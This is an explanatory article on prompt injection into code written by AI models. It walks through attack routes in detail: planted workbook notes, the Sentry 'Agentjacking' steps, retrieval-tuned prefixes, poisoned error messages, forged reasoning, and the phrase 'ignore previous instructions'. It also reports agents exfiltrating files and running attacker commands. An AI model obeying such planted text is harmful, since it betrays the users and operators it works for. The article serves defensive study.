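# Prompt injection into generated code: how documents and web pages steer the programs that AI models write

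## How a model goes from reading a file to running code

Prompt injection into generated code is an attack on AI systems that write and run programs. An attacker plants instructions in a document, a web page or the output of another program. A model reads them while working for someone else, then writes code that follows them. That code could send a private file to an outside address or use computing time that another person pays for. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not an account on the system or a flaw in the programming language.

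### The context window

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. While producing text, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and on what is in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares the window to "working memory". The window holds the user's messages, the model's own replies and the results that tools return. Earlier turns normally stay in it as the conversation grows, so a sentence from the start of the conversation can still affect the model's tenth reply. Some models' windows can hold a million tokens.

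An application typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any attached file into one sequence, which the model continues. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

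Some older technologies also mixed commands with data, and engineers fixed them by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the handset. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) explains that the Signaling System 7 standard of the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a surname. A parameterised query keeps the input separate from the command, so the database never executes what the attacker typed. LLMs have no equivalent. Developers train models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and they mark which passages are data, but David C regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that does not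 separate instructions from data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives two other objections to comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL injection mostly stays inside a database, whereas an injected prompt can use any permissions and tools the application has. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection also varies in outcome from run to run.

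The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Brodt and colleagues classify the attack by who carries it out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, describes a case involving generated code, in which MathGPT, an application that turned mathematics problems into Python, reportedly exposed its OpenAI access key to a user who entered something other than a mathematics problem. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing another person's task, and the model follows them. The user is then the victim, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

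### The code-generation step

In the code-generation step of many tasks, the model uses its context to write a program, query, spreadsheet formula or shell command that a computer will execute. Any text that has influenced the context by then can influence that code.

The simplest product built around this step is the code interpreter, a tool that runs code written by a model during a conversation, usually to analyze data or make files. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes a model that writes Python and a container that runs it. The container is a virtual machine with 1 GB of memory by default, and it expires after 20 minutes without use. When the code fails, the model can use the error message to rewrite it and run it again until it works, a cycle called the repair loop. A coding agent reads a whole software project, edits the files and runs commands over many steps, often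 with nobody checking each one.

Both products normally run their code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks, secrets and computing resources the code can reach. Products differ in how much egress (network traffic from the sandbox to outside addresses) they allow. The Python environment that ChatGPT uses for data analysis cannot make external web requests, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*.

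AI models now routinely write and run code. ChatGPT does this when a user uploads a spreadsheet, and OpenAI offers developers the same ability as a ready-made tool.

### A supplier's price workbook

An analyst receives a price workbook from a supplier. It has 400 rows, one for each product, with columns for item code, category, unit price and free-text notes such as "minimum order two pallets". The analyst uploads the workbook to an AI assistant and asks for a bar chart of the average price in each category. The supplier, who is not an attacker in this example, wrote every word in the sheet, and those words reach the model at several points.

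1. The analyst uploads the file. The assistant's software copies the workbook into the sandbox and also puts part of its text into the context. How much depends on the product. UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, has ChatGPT reading the first several rows to learn the column names and data types. OpenAI's *File inputs*, which covers the interface for developers, describes software that parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds header information and a model-written summary. By that route all 400 rows could enter, notes included. At fifty tokens a row they would come to 20,000 tokens, a small part of a large context window. **The supplier's text enters here for the first time.**

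2. The model takes a look at the data. It writes a line or two of Python to print some rows, and the printed rows return to it as tool output. **Supplier text enters again.**

3. The model writes the chart program. This is the main code-generation step. The program opens the full workbook in the sandbox, converts the prices to numbers, averages them by category and draws the bars. No new supplier text enters, but some of the old text is now part of the program, because the code has to refer to the supplier's column names.

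4. The program runs and fails. In row 317 the supplier typed "12.40 per carton" in the price column, and Python cannot turn that into a number. The error message quotes the cell, and the message goes back to the model. **Supplier text enters through the error.** If the assistant had read only the first several rows, this would be the first the model had read of row 317.

5. The model repairs the code. It adds a line to deal with prices that contain words, perhaps printing the affected rows to check them, and runs the program again. **Any rows it prints enter the context.** The repair is a second code-generation step, and the model takes it with the supplier's own wording in the error message just above.

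6. The assistant returns the chart. If the model inspects the image before handing it over, **the category names along the axis enter once more, this time as a picture.** Everything from the earlier steps normally remains in the context for the analyst's next question.

The workbook thus exists in two places, as text in the context and as a file in the sandbox, and a row can be in the file without the model ever reading it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that fetches a 10,000-row spreadsheet, filters it in code and prints five rows. Only those five reach the model. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) If one of the supplier's notes had been an instruction to the model, it would have travelled by the same routes as "minimum order two pallets".

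It is harder to establish how clearly the software marks the supplier's text as someone else's. In *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that attached text seemed to be "simply appended" to the user's message, without a file name, and asked for details because of what this might mean for prompt injection. This evidence comes from one person's test of one interface.

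### The demonstrations of 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built on GPT-4. Even text that was invisible to human readers of a web page could steer the Bing sidebar. The paper's evidence consisted of worked examples and qualitative observations. Its argument that processing retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code has held up well.

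Later that year OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a code interpreter, which made the analogy fairly literal. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise* reproduces a post of 10 November 2023 in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned of the danger. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole* gives a fuller account of Rehberger's attack, which the editor Avram Piltch repeated. Piltch uploaded a file containing a fake password and a fake access key, then pasted in the address of a web page he had written, which contained a weather forecast and instructions for the model. ChatGPT summarized the weather. It also collected the contents of the uploaded files, encoded them into a web address on Piltch's server and sent them there, where he found the password in his log. The attack also worked on an uploaded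 spreadsheet. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

It did not work every time. Piltch tried for several days, and ChatGPT sometimes refused to load the page, sometimes replied that it could not transmit file data, and sometimes produced a link that he had to click before any data left. He kept no count, so the article supports only the claim that it often worked. The model and the product are no longer current, but the version with the link is still instructive because a user's click can send data out even when the sandbox has no outbound network access.

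### Fixed tool calls and free-form code

Before models had code interpreters, they could act on the world through fixed tool calls. The developer defines a list of functions, and the model writes a structured request, usually in a text format called JSON, that names one function and supplies its arguments. An assistant can use a currency-conversion tool to convert dollars to euros, but it can't use that tool to delete a file, however persuasive the text in its context, because the developer didn't give the tool that function.

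Attackers can still misuse the tools on the list. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) describes Rehberger's May 2023 demonstration against ChatGPT's plugins, which were fixed tools of this sort. A web page retrieved through one plugin caused ChatGPT to call a second plugin that read the user's Gmail, and then to call the first again to send the result to an outside address. The designers had supplied every function in that chain. If the user had not connected the email plugin, the page could not have used it to read their email.

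A program that a model writes can open any file, start any process, import any installed package and contact any address that its environment allows, and it can repeat these actions thousands of times. The sandbox, rather than a list of tools, therefore limits what a steered model can do.

Developers accept this because code works well. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that predefined tools restrict what a model can do. They let models act by writing Python, and returned results and error messages to the model after each run. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code had or tied for the highest success rate for 12 of 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it wrote its actions in code and 52.4% when it wrote them in JSON.

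*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 14 newer models, using 309 tasks sampled from a standard benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. Three older OpenAI models scored roughly 20 to 27 percentage points lower with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their scripts. Patel and colleagues still regard JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed agents. Neither study measured security, and the functions in the 2026 comparison were stand-ins that contacted no outside service. The results explain why developers are drawn to code, but they don't show how easily planted text can steer it.

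Anthropic also argues that presenting tools as code reduces the text a model has to process, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 in one of its examples. It adds that running model-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

The two designs also overlap, because a model usually reaches a code interpreter through a fixed tool call. In the experiments of Patel and colleagues, the model called a function named "execute" whose argument was a shell command containing a Python script. This is one tool with one text field, but the field accepts any program, so the number of tools is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the system's tools. If one of those tools runs code, that access extends to everything the sandbox allows.

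## Which inputs are untrusted, and how they reach the model

The assistant had no way of knowing that the supplier who wrote the price workbook meant no harm. The analyst could more easily have established that someone outside the company wrote the notes column. An input's trust level depends on who could have written it. If that includes anyone other than the user or the operator (the organization that runs the assistant), the input is untrusted.

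Whether an input is untrusted depends on who can write to it, so an operator can decide before anyone reads the text. The operator can check who can edit a folder, open an issue or fill in a form. It is much harder to find out whether someone wrote a particular paragraph in bad faith. Some untrusted inputs also deserve less trust than others. A supplier is known, has a contract and can edit only one workbook, whereas anyone with an internet connection can comment on a public web page.

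### What trust level does not measure

An input's trust level does not depend on whether it looks suspicious. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent used Python to read price workbooks from three invented cloud-hosting companies and pick the cheapest. The first doctored version of the most expensive company's workbook had hidden columns, an extra sheet and cells that imitated messages from the agent's own software, all promoting an invented European pricing directive. Claude Sonnet 5, on a low-effort setting, reported the text as an injection and ignored it.

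The second version contained no instructions. The author converted the company's prices to dollars at the correct rate but put a false exchange rate in one cell, in white text. The false rate made the prices look about a fifth lower. Sonnet 5 and the larger Opus 5, at its highest effort setting, both used it and picked the wrong company. A separate safety scan by Opus caught the white text, but passed the file after the author changed the text to an ordinary color and left the row too short to display the last line.

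This was one writer's informal test, and the article does not give the number of runs. A false exchange rate is not an instruction, so strictly speaking it is not prompt injection. But the two versions are equally untrusted because the same outsider wrote both, even though a scan for suspicious wording treats them differently.

A file is still untrusted input when the user chose to open it. The analyst uploaded the workbook to get a task done and may have looked at only ten of the 400 rows. When Tom's Hardware reproduced the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, the editor pasted in the malicious page's address himself, as a real victim might. If software treats an attachment as the user's own words, whoever wrote the attachment can give instructions with the user's authority.

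The reputation of the system that delivered the text is also a poor guide to whether the text can be trusted. A reliable email service still delivers messages from strangers, and a well-run job site publishes whatever its advertisers write. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a large sample of the public web for planted instructions and traced 17.6% of those they found to material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job postings. These postings appeared on 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts (roughly, websites).

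### The channels

**Spreadsheets.** Excel shows a person only the unhidden cells of one sheet at a time, but a Python library can also return hidden rows, columns and sheets, along with cell comments and document properties. Comments on column headings are especially important because they often explain units or codes, so the model has good reason to read them before writing any calculation.

**Web pages.** A web server sends a page in two parts: headers, which the browser reads but doesn't display, and a body, usually in HTML. Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 of 15,387 planted instructions in headers, mostly in non-standard fields such as "X-AI". Others were in HTML comments, in data meant for search engines and in metadata that messaging services use to build link previews. Through a preview, the text could reach a model that never opened the page. About 70%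 of the instructions were in places that browsers never display. The share rises to 87% with the addition of text hidden by page styling, for example by matching its color to the background.

How much of this reaches the model depends on the software that fetches the page. A tool that reduces the page to plain text discards the headers, but it may keep a white-on-white sentence while removing the styling that shows it was hidden. In summarization tests, models followed planted instructions more often in plain text (3.9% of runs) than in HTML (1.1%), although some of the HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model. A model that writes its own program to fetch a page can print the full response, including the headers.

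A coding agent reads a project's documentation, source code comments, configuration files and test data. In an open-source project, anyone whose contribution a maintainer has accepted may have written them. Each package the project depends on has its own authors, and its files are often stored on the developer's machine. Several coding agents also look for a file of standing instructions in the project and are designed to follow it. Anyone who can change that file can instruct the agent without disguising the instructions.

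Some agents run in automated pipelines, where a new issue or a failed build starts the work and nobody uploads a file. Their untrusted inputs include error reports and the titles and bodies of issues. They also include file names, since whoever sends a file chooses its name, and an agent that lists a folder will read it. The output of earlier steps can be untrusted too. If one model summarizes customer emails and a second writes code from the summaries, customers still influence what the second model reads. The first model may have reworded a planted instruction without removing it.

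### Hard cases

A retailer might keep its orders in its own database, behind its own login. Its staff and software write the item codes, prices and order numbers, but customers type the delivery instructions at checkout, so trust has to be graded by column rather than by database. Customer text enters the model's context if a query prints ten sample rows, but not if it only adds up last month's sales.

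A colleague's workbook is harder to grade. Suppose she wrote three of its tabs and imported the fourth from a supplier's export. Her name is on the email and in the document properties, but the supplier wrote the fourth tab, and a lookup formula on her summary tab may have copied some of his text there too. Unless the assistant's software can keep the tabs separate, the whole workbook should get the grade of its least trusted tab. Often the person who uploads it won't know that anything was imported. When the authorship is unknown, the cautious choice is to treat the workbook as if anyone could have written it.

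Error messages from trusted tools can mix text written by the tool's developers with text from the data being processed. In the message about row 317 of the price workbook, "could not convert string to float" came from Python's developers and "12.40 per carton" came from the supplier. Compilers, test runners and databases also quote the value that caused a problem, because this makes the message more useful. The software that passes the message on may be unable to identify where the quotation starts and ends, so the whole message should normally get the same grade as the data the failing program was handling.

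Most inputs are untrusted by this standard. Few files on a developer's machine are free of outside influence, and even the user's own request may include a paragraph from a website. Labeling an input untrusted is a reason to limit what the generated code can do after the model reads it, not to accuse the author or forbid the model to read it. The test can also mistake an untrusted input for a trusted one, because someone who steals a colleague's password can write as that colleague, and a list of authorized editors won't reveal the theft.

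### The Sentry case

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack that used an error report from a tool that developers trust. Tenet, which specializes in securing AI agents, named the attack "Agentjacking".

Sentry collects error reports from running software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page can send a report to Sentry for the site's developers to read. The report must include a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies the project, and any visitor can find this key in the page's source code. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the key as safe to keep public because it only lets people submit new events and gives no access to existing information. That was reasonable when only people read the reports, because they would probably have recognized a stranger's fake report as junk.

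Coding agents then began to read the same reports through Sentry's MCP server, which connects the service to AI models. The Hacker News (2026) sets out the attack that this made possible:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website.
2. The attacker submits a fake error event. Its text includes formatting that imitates Sentry's own layout, with a "Resolution" that contains a command.
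3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The agent fetches them through the MCP server and receives the fake event, which looks the same as Sentry's guidance.
5. The agent runs the command with the developer's own permissions.

In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled on a public registry, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A criminal's version could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets from the developer's machine. The developer had asked for the reports, a reputable company had delivered them, and the text looked like routine repair advice. But anyone who had looked at the website's source code could have written that text.

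Tenet's success rate of 85% and its count of at least 2,388 exposed organizations are a security vendor's own figures and need some care. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organizations and succeeded 85% of the time, while Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organizations ran the test package. Both accounts can be right only if Tenet tested noticeably more than 100 organizations, or if the 85% refers to attempts instead of organizations. The 2,388 organizations are those whose public keys would accept a fake event, which is what Sentry designed the keys to do. The count doesn't show how many of them had connected a coding agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, it is unclear whether anybody has used the technique in a real attack.

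The tests covered Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. An agent in a sandbox with no outbound network access could not have downloaded the package, so Tenet goes too far in claiming that the attack is invisible to every security control. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxed agents also acted on the fake reports, but it doesn't describe the sandboxes.

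Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. An attacker can get around the filter by choosing different words. Sentry does have a point, because the service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers and cannot easily distinguish a genuine crash from an invented one. Its MCP server could at least label the parts of a report that the sender wrote. This would help the agent's software assign a trust level, but David C observed that such labels in general do not guarantee that the model treats the labeled text as data.

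### How common planted instructions are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as those in articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and inspected examples by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one address in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

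Site operators had written 80.6% of these, while visitors' comments accounted for only 1.8%. Many operators seem to have been defending their sites against automated readers, for example by forbidding the reuse of personal information or asking any AI system to identify itself.

To study the purpose of the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. The largest group (8,469) was meant to make a model produce garbage. Only 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Another 598 were honeypots, traps that get an agent to reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. A site owner may have a legitimate reason to set such a trap, but an agent that obeyed it would still make a connection its user never requested.

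Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis reporting a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

These counts are best read as a minimum. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages, and it would have missed ShiftMag's exchange rate. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and a hostile site can hide planted text from the crawler by showing it only to AI agents. More importantly for generated code, the survey does not cover emailed workbooks, private issue trackers or error reports, so the low rate on public pages does not show how common planted text is in those channels.

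### Whether a planted document is ever retrieved

Many applications search a large collection of documents and pass the model only the few that best match the user's question, so a planted document must be among those few to reach the model. The usual method converts the question and each document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector *u* and each document's vector *v*, (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction. It retrieves the documents with the highest scores.

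Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, object that earlier experiments often skipped the retrieval step. One common design put the attack in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Chang, Bao and colleagues instead planted one malicious item in each of 11 standard collections, the largest of which they list at 8.8 million documents, and used ordinary questions. Without special preparation, the malicious item never appeared in the results. An instruction to copy a private key has little in common with a question about travel expenses, and many legitimate documents match the question better.

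Chang and colleagues got malicious text retrieved by putting a short prefix in front of it. An automated search tried many strings of tokens, measured how similar each made the planted item to the target question, and concentrated on the kinds that scored best. The search needed no access to the collection or to the embedding model's internals, only the ability to submit text to the model and receive vectors back. Prefixes of as few as ten tokens could be enough, and the attack achieved nearly 100% retrieval across eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embedding models, the cost was as low as $0.21 per target question.

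The attacker has to anticipate the question, because the prefix is tuned to it. This limits attacks on unusual requests much more than attacks on routine ones such as "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?". In one test of a complete system, a user asked about a common business topic. In about 80% of trials, a single planted email led a group of GPT-4o agents to run a Python script that sent out private login keys. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the test is better evidence that the search can retrieve a planted email than of what current models would do after reading it.

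The barrier exists only where a similarity search selects the text. When a user uploads a workbook or supplies a web address, the software loads it regardless of what it contains. The fake Sentry reports didn't need a tuned prefix either, because the agent had requested unresolved issues and new reports are unresolved by default.

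## How planted text changes the code a model writes

Suppose the supplier who sent the price workbook is dishonest. The analyst uploads the same 400 rows and asks for the same bar chart, but this time the supplier has written some of the cells with the assistant in mind. That text can change what runs in the sandbox by four routes:

1. **Added step.** The model obeys an instruction in the workbook and adds a step to its program.
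2. **Copied fragment.** The model copies a piece of code or a configuration value from the workbook into its program.
3. **Run-time value.** The model writes a program that works on ordinary data, but a value in the workbook changes the meaning of a query or command when the program runs.
4. **Planted error.** The program fails, the error message quotes the supplier's text, and the model follows that text when it rewrites the program.

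One attack can combine several of these, but each needs a different defense.

### An added step

The analyst has uploaded the workbook and a quotation from a rival supplier. In the notes column of row 6 of the workbook, after the delivery terms, the dishonest supplier adds a sentence written as if by the analyst, asking the assistant to finish by checking the rival's quotation against its own online price service.

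The model prints the first several rows, reads the note and writes its program. Most of the program does what the analyst wanted, but the last few lines open the rival's quotation and send its contents to the supplier's web address. This works only if the sandbox allows outbound network connections. The chart is correct, so the analyst has little reason to read the code.

Each line is valid Python, and a legitimate program could contain the same lines if the analyst wanted to use a price-checking service. A tool that inspects only the code can detect that the program sends a file somewhere, but not that the request to send it came from the supplier.

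*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer business questions by writing SQL and Python, and lists data suppliers among the likely attackers. In one example, a user asks for a reconciliation of the fourth-quarter figures. An outsider has written a note cell asking the agent to export the full customer contact list as well, and the agent includes the list in its output.

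An instruction can also change a step the program needed anyway. In another of their examples, a planted file tells the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5, while the description of the revenue column says to use the amounts as stored. The system has no rule about which source takes precedence, and the agent follows the file. The supplier could similarly add a note telling readers to leave certain product lines out of any average. Such a note would be hard to distinguish from honest documentation, because suppliers often have good reasons to tell buyers which rows to skip.

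### A copied fragment

The prices in the workbook come in several formats, so the program needs a function to convert them. The supplier adds a sheet about the file format, with a short Python function that reads every price correctly. One line of the function also downloads a table of carton sizes from the supplier's website. The model copies the function into the program.

The sheet contains no commands, so a filter that searches for them would miss the planted text. A configuration value can work the same way. If the sheet gives a web address for current exchange rates, the model may put that address in the program because the program needs those rates.

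Wang and colleagues describe two versions of this attack on data agents. In one, an attacker plants SQL in a cell or column comment, and the model may include it in its next query. In the other, the attacker plants Python or shell commands in file paths, configuration values or free-text notes.

Coding assistants that look up documentation face the same problem on a larger scale. *ImportSnare*, a 2025 paper, describes poisoned programming manuals that get an attacker's package into generated code. The package might have the name of a popular plotting library with "safe" added. The attack depends on the model relying on the manual and the developer accepting the model's suggestion. The poisoned manuals also contain text that pushes the model to recommend the package, so the attack doesn't rely on copying alone.

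The copied code can do harm without being malicious if it contains a security flaw. According to *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), when an earlier experiment added programs with known security flaws to the collection that a coding model searched, the model wrote vulnerable code substantially more often. An attacker could exploit such a flaw months later, after the developer has deployed the code.

A tester can check whether the model copied a fragment or followed an instruction by deleting every sentence addressed to the model and running the task again. If the fragment still appears in the program, the model copied it. Software can also detect copying by searching for functions or web addresses that appear in both the workbook and the program, although it will also find harmless overlaps, such as column names.

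### A value that acts when the program runs

The analyst now asks how the supplier's prices compare with last year's, which are in the company's purchasing database. The model writes a program that takes each item code from the workbook and pastes it into the text of an SQL query. This works for a code such as "BX-204", but the supplier's item code in row 350 contains a quotation mark followed by some SQL. The quotation mark ends the value early, so the database treats the rest of the item code as part of the query and returns last year's prices from every supplier.

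The model may never have read row 350, and it would have written the same program for data from an honest supplier. Training a model to resist planted instructions therefore doesn't help in this case. The attack is almost the same as classic code injection, in which a program treats an attacker's data as code, except that a model wrote the vulnerable program.

The established remedies still work. If the program uses a parameterized query, the database treats the whole item code as a value, so the code in row 350 matches no product. For shell commands, the program can pass a file name as a separate argument instead of pasting it into the command line. Parameterized queries don't cover the names of tables and columns, so a program that takes those from the workbook should check them against a fixed list. An operator can require these practices and have a code-checking tool reject programs that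 don't follow them.

The software around the model can have the same weakness. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. They class it as an ordinary software fault when such an agent's parser runs part of the model's output as code. The fault is more serious than usual because the agent can reach the user's files and passwords.

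Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for security flaws, and tested them on 217 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities that they hadn't used to write the rules. The new rules found 75.1% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 13.8% for a standard set. The vulnerabilities included other faults, such as missing permission checks. A preliminary search of live code also produced many results that people had to sort by hand. Ordinary tools can find much of this kind of flaw, but only after someone adapts them to agents.

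Planted text can add a step to the code a model writes, and no equivalent of a parameterized query prevents this, because LLMs don't separate instructions from data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to summarize a company's products but deletes a database table after reading a malicious product description. The model wrote the well-formed deletion command itself. Parameterizing the query would make no difference, because the planted text influenced which command the model chose.

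Developers can limit an agent to a set of queries written in advance, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* argues that they would then have to predict all the data future tasks will need. The paper instead proposes tracking where data goes, so that unsanitized text from the database never reaches the prompt.

### An error message that guides the repair

In the workbook without planted text, the program stopped at row 317 because Python could not convert the price "12.40 per carton" to a number, and the error message quoted the cell. A dishonest supplier puts a price in the same cell and adds what looks like technical advice, saying that this price format requires a certain package, which the supplier controls. Python stops at the cell again, and its genuine error message now includes the supplier's advice. The model reads the message, installs the package and runs the program again.

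The model may not read row 317 until the program fails, so the supplier can choose when the model sees this text. The model also can't easily skip the price column, because the chart depends on it.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested whether planted text works better in an error message than elsewhere. They built a small to-do-list application, gave an attacker control of its backend (the part that runs on a server), and asked a coding agent to repair a failing test. They put the same text in a debugging document, in a log of the failure, or in the error the backend returned to the agent. In each case, the task included an instruction to look in the place where the text was. Each percentage below comes from 45 trials, 15 for each of three harmful actions.

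| Where the planted text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned to the agent | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Part of this very large gap may exist because the text offered advice on recovering from a failure, which fits an error message better than a reference document. The attacker was also more powerful than the supplier, because a live backend can send a new message after every attempt and adapt it to what the agent has just done. The supplier has to write the cell in advance and hope that an error quotes it. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to the workbook, although the ranking probably holds.

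Fu and colleagues also tried ten attacks on two commercial coding agents, with success rates of 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Neither agent changed a file's permissions when the error message contained an explicit request to do so. When Fu and colleagues rewrote the request as a higher-level diagnosis, Codex made the change in 46.7% of trials and Claude Code in 40.0%.

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) gave four models a fake code-search tool that returned an instruction to email the contents of the workspace to an outsider. Compliance averaged 16.7% across the models when the instruction came with a successful result and 50% when it came in an error message.

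The test was small, and the 50% means that two of the four models complied with one error message. Qwen3-Coder didn't comply with that error but did comply with some of the successful results. After Patel and Pai varied the error's wording and layout, every model complied with at least one version, but they didn't tune the successful results in the same way. They suggest that an error puts a model into a "corrective reasoning mode", but they call this explanation speculative.

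Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, both refused the instruction when Patel and Pai sent them the same messages. The 61.3% success rate on Codex came from a test with a different model (GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.5) and a different request, which may explain the different results. That test asked Codex to install a package, which is a common repair, whereas emailing a workspace to a stranger is hard to present as one.

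### Why models follow text from the wrong source

An application tags each passage in the context with a role, and the user doesn't see these tags. They usually distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies and tool output. The supplier's note arrives as tool output, so a model that treated text according to its tag would not follow the note's instructions.

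Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's role mainly from its style and much less from its tags. To test this, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with internal numbers *h*, the probe estimates the probability of each role, such as P(user | *h*) or P(reasoning | *h*).

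Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to real conversations. In one conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

In the test more relevant to a workbook, which used 200 conversations and four models, Ye and colleagues labeled user-written messages as tool output. The probe still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. A supplier's note in the analyst's voice is similar, because it reads like user text but reaches the model as tool output.

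Planted text can also imitate the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. Adding a forged passage of reasoning that concluded the upload was permitted raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

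In a separate test with harmful chat requests, the researchers had another model rewrite the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewrite may also have made the argument less persuasive, but that seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

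The probe could also predict which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put one upload command into 212 different settings, 24% of which stated that the next text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave it the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The 5% of settings with the highest probability all stated that the next text came from the user.

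This is good evidence about the models tested. The probes covered four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and only the companies that own closed models can run probes on them. The forgery attacks did include closed models, up to GPT-5, but newer models have since replaced those. Ye and colleagues also conclude that models which resist injection have memorized familiar attacks, but their results only suggest this and don't prove it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the imitation software messages in ShiftMag's workbook, it may have recognized a known trick or correctly identified where the messages came from.

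Role confusion helps to explain the added step and the planted error, where the supplier's words pass for someone else's. It is irrelevant to a run-time value that the model never reads. It also leaves out cases in which the model knows that a passage is data but is mistaken about whose data it is. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe these cases. Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for trusted data such as the sender's address on an email, *U* for untrusted data such as its body, and *A* for the attacker's text inside *U*. In an ordinary injection, the model's output is almost the same as if *A* had been an instruction:

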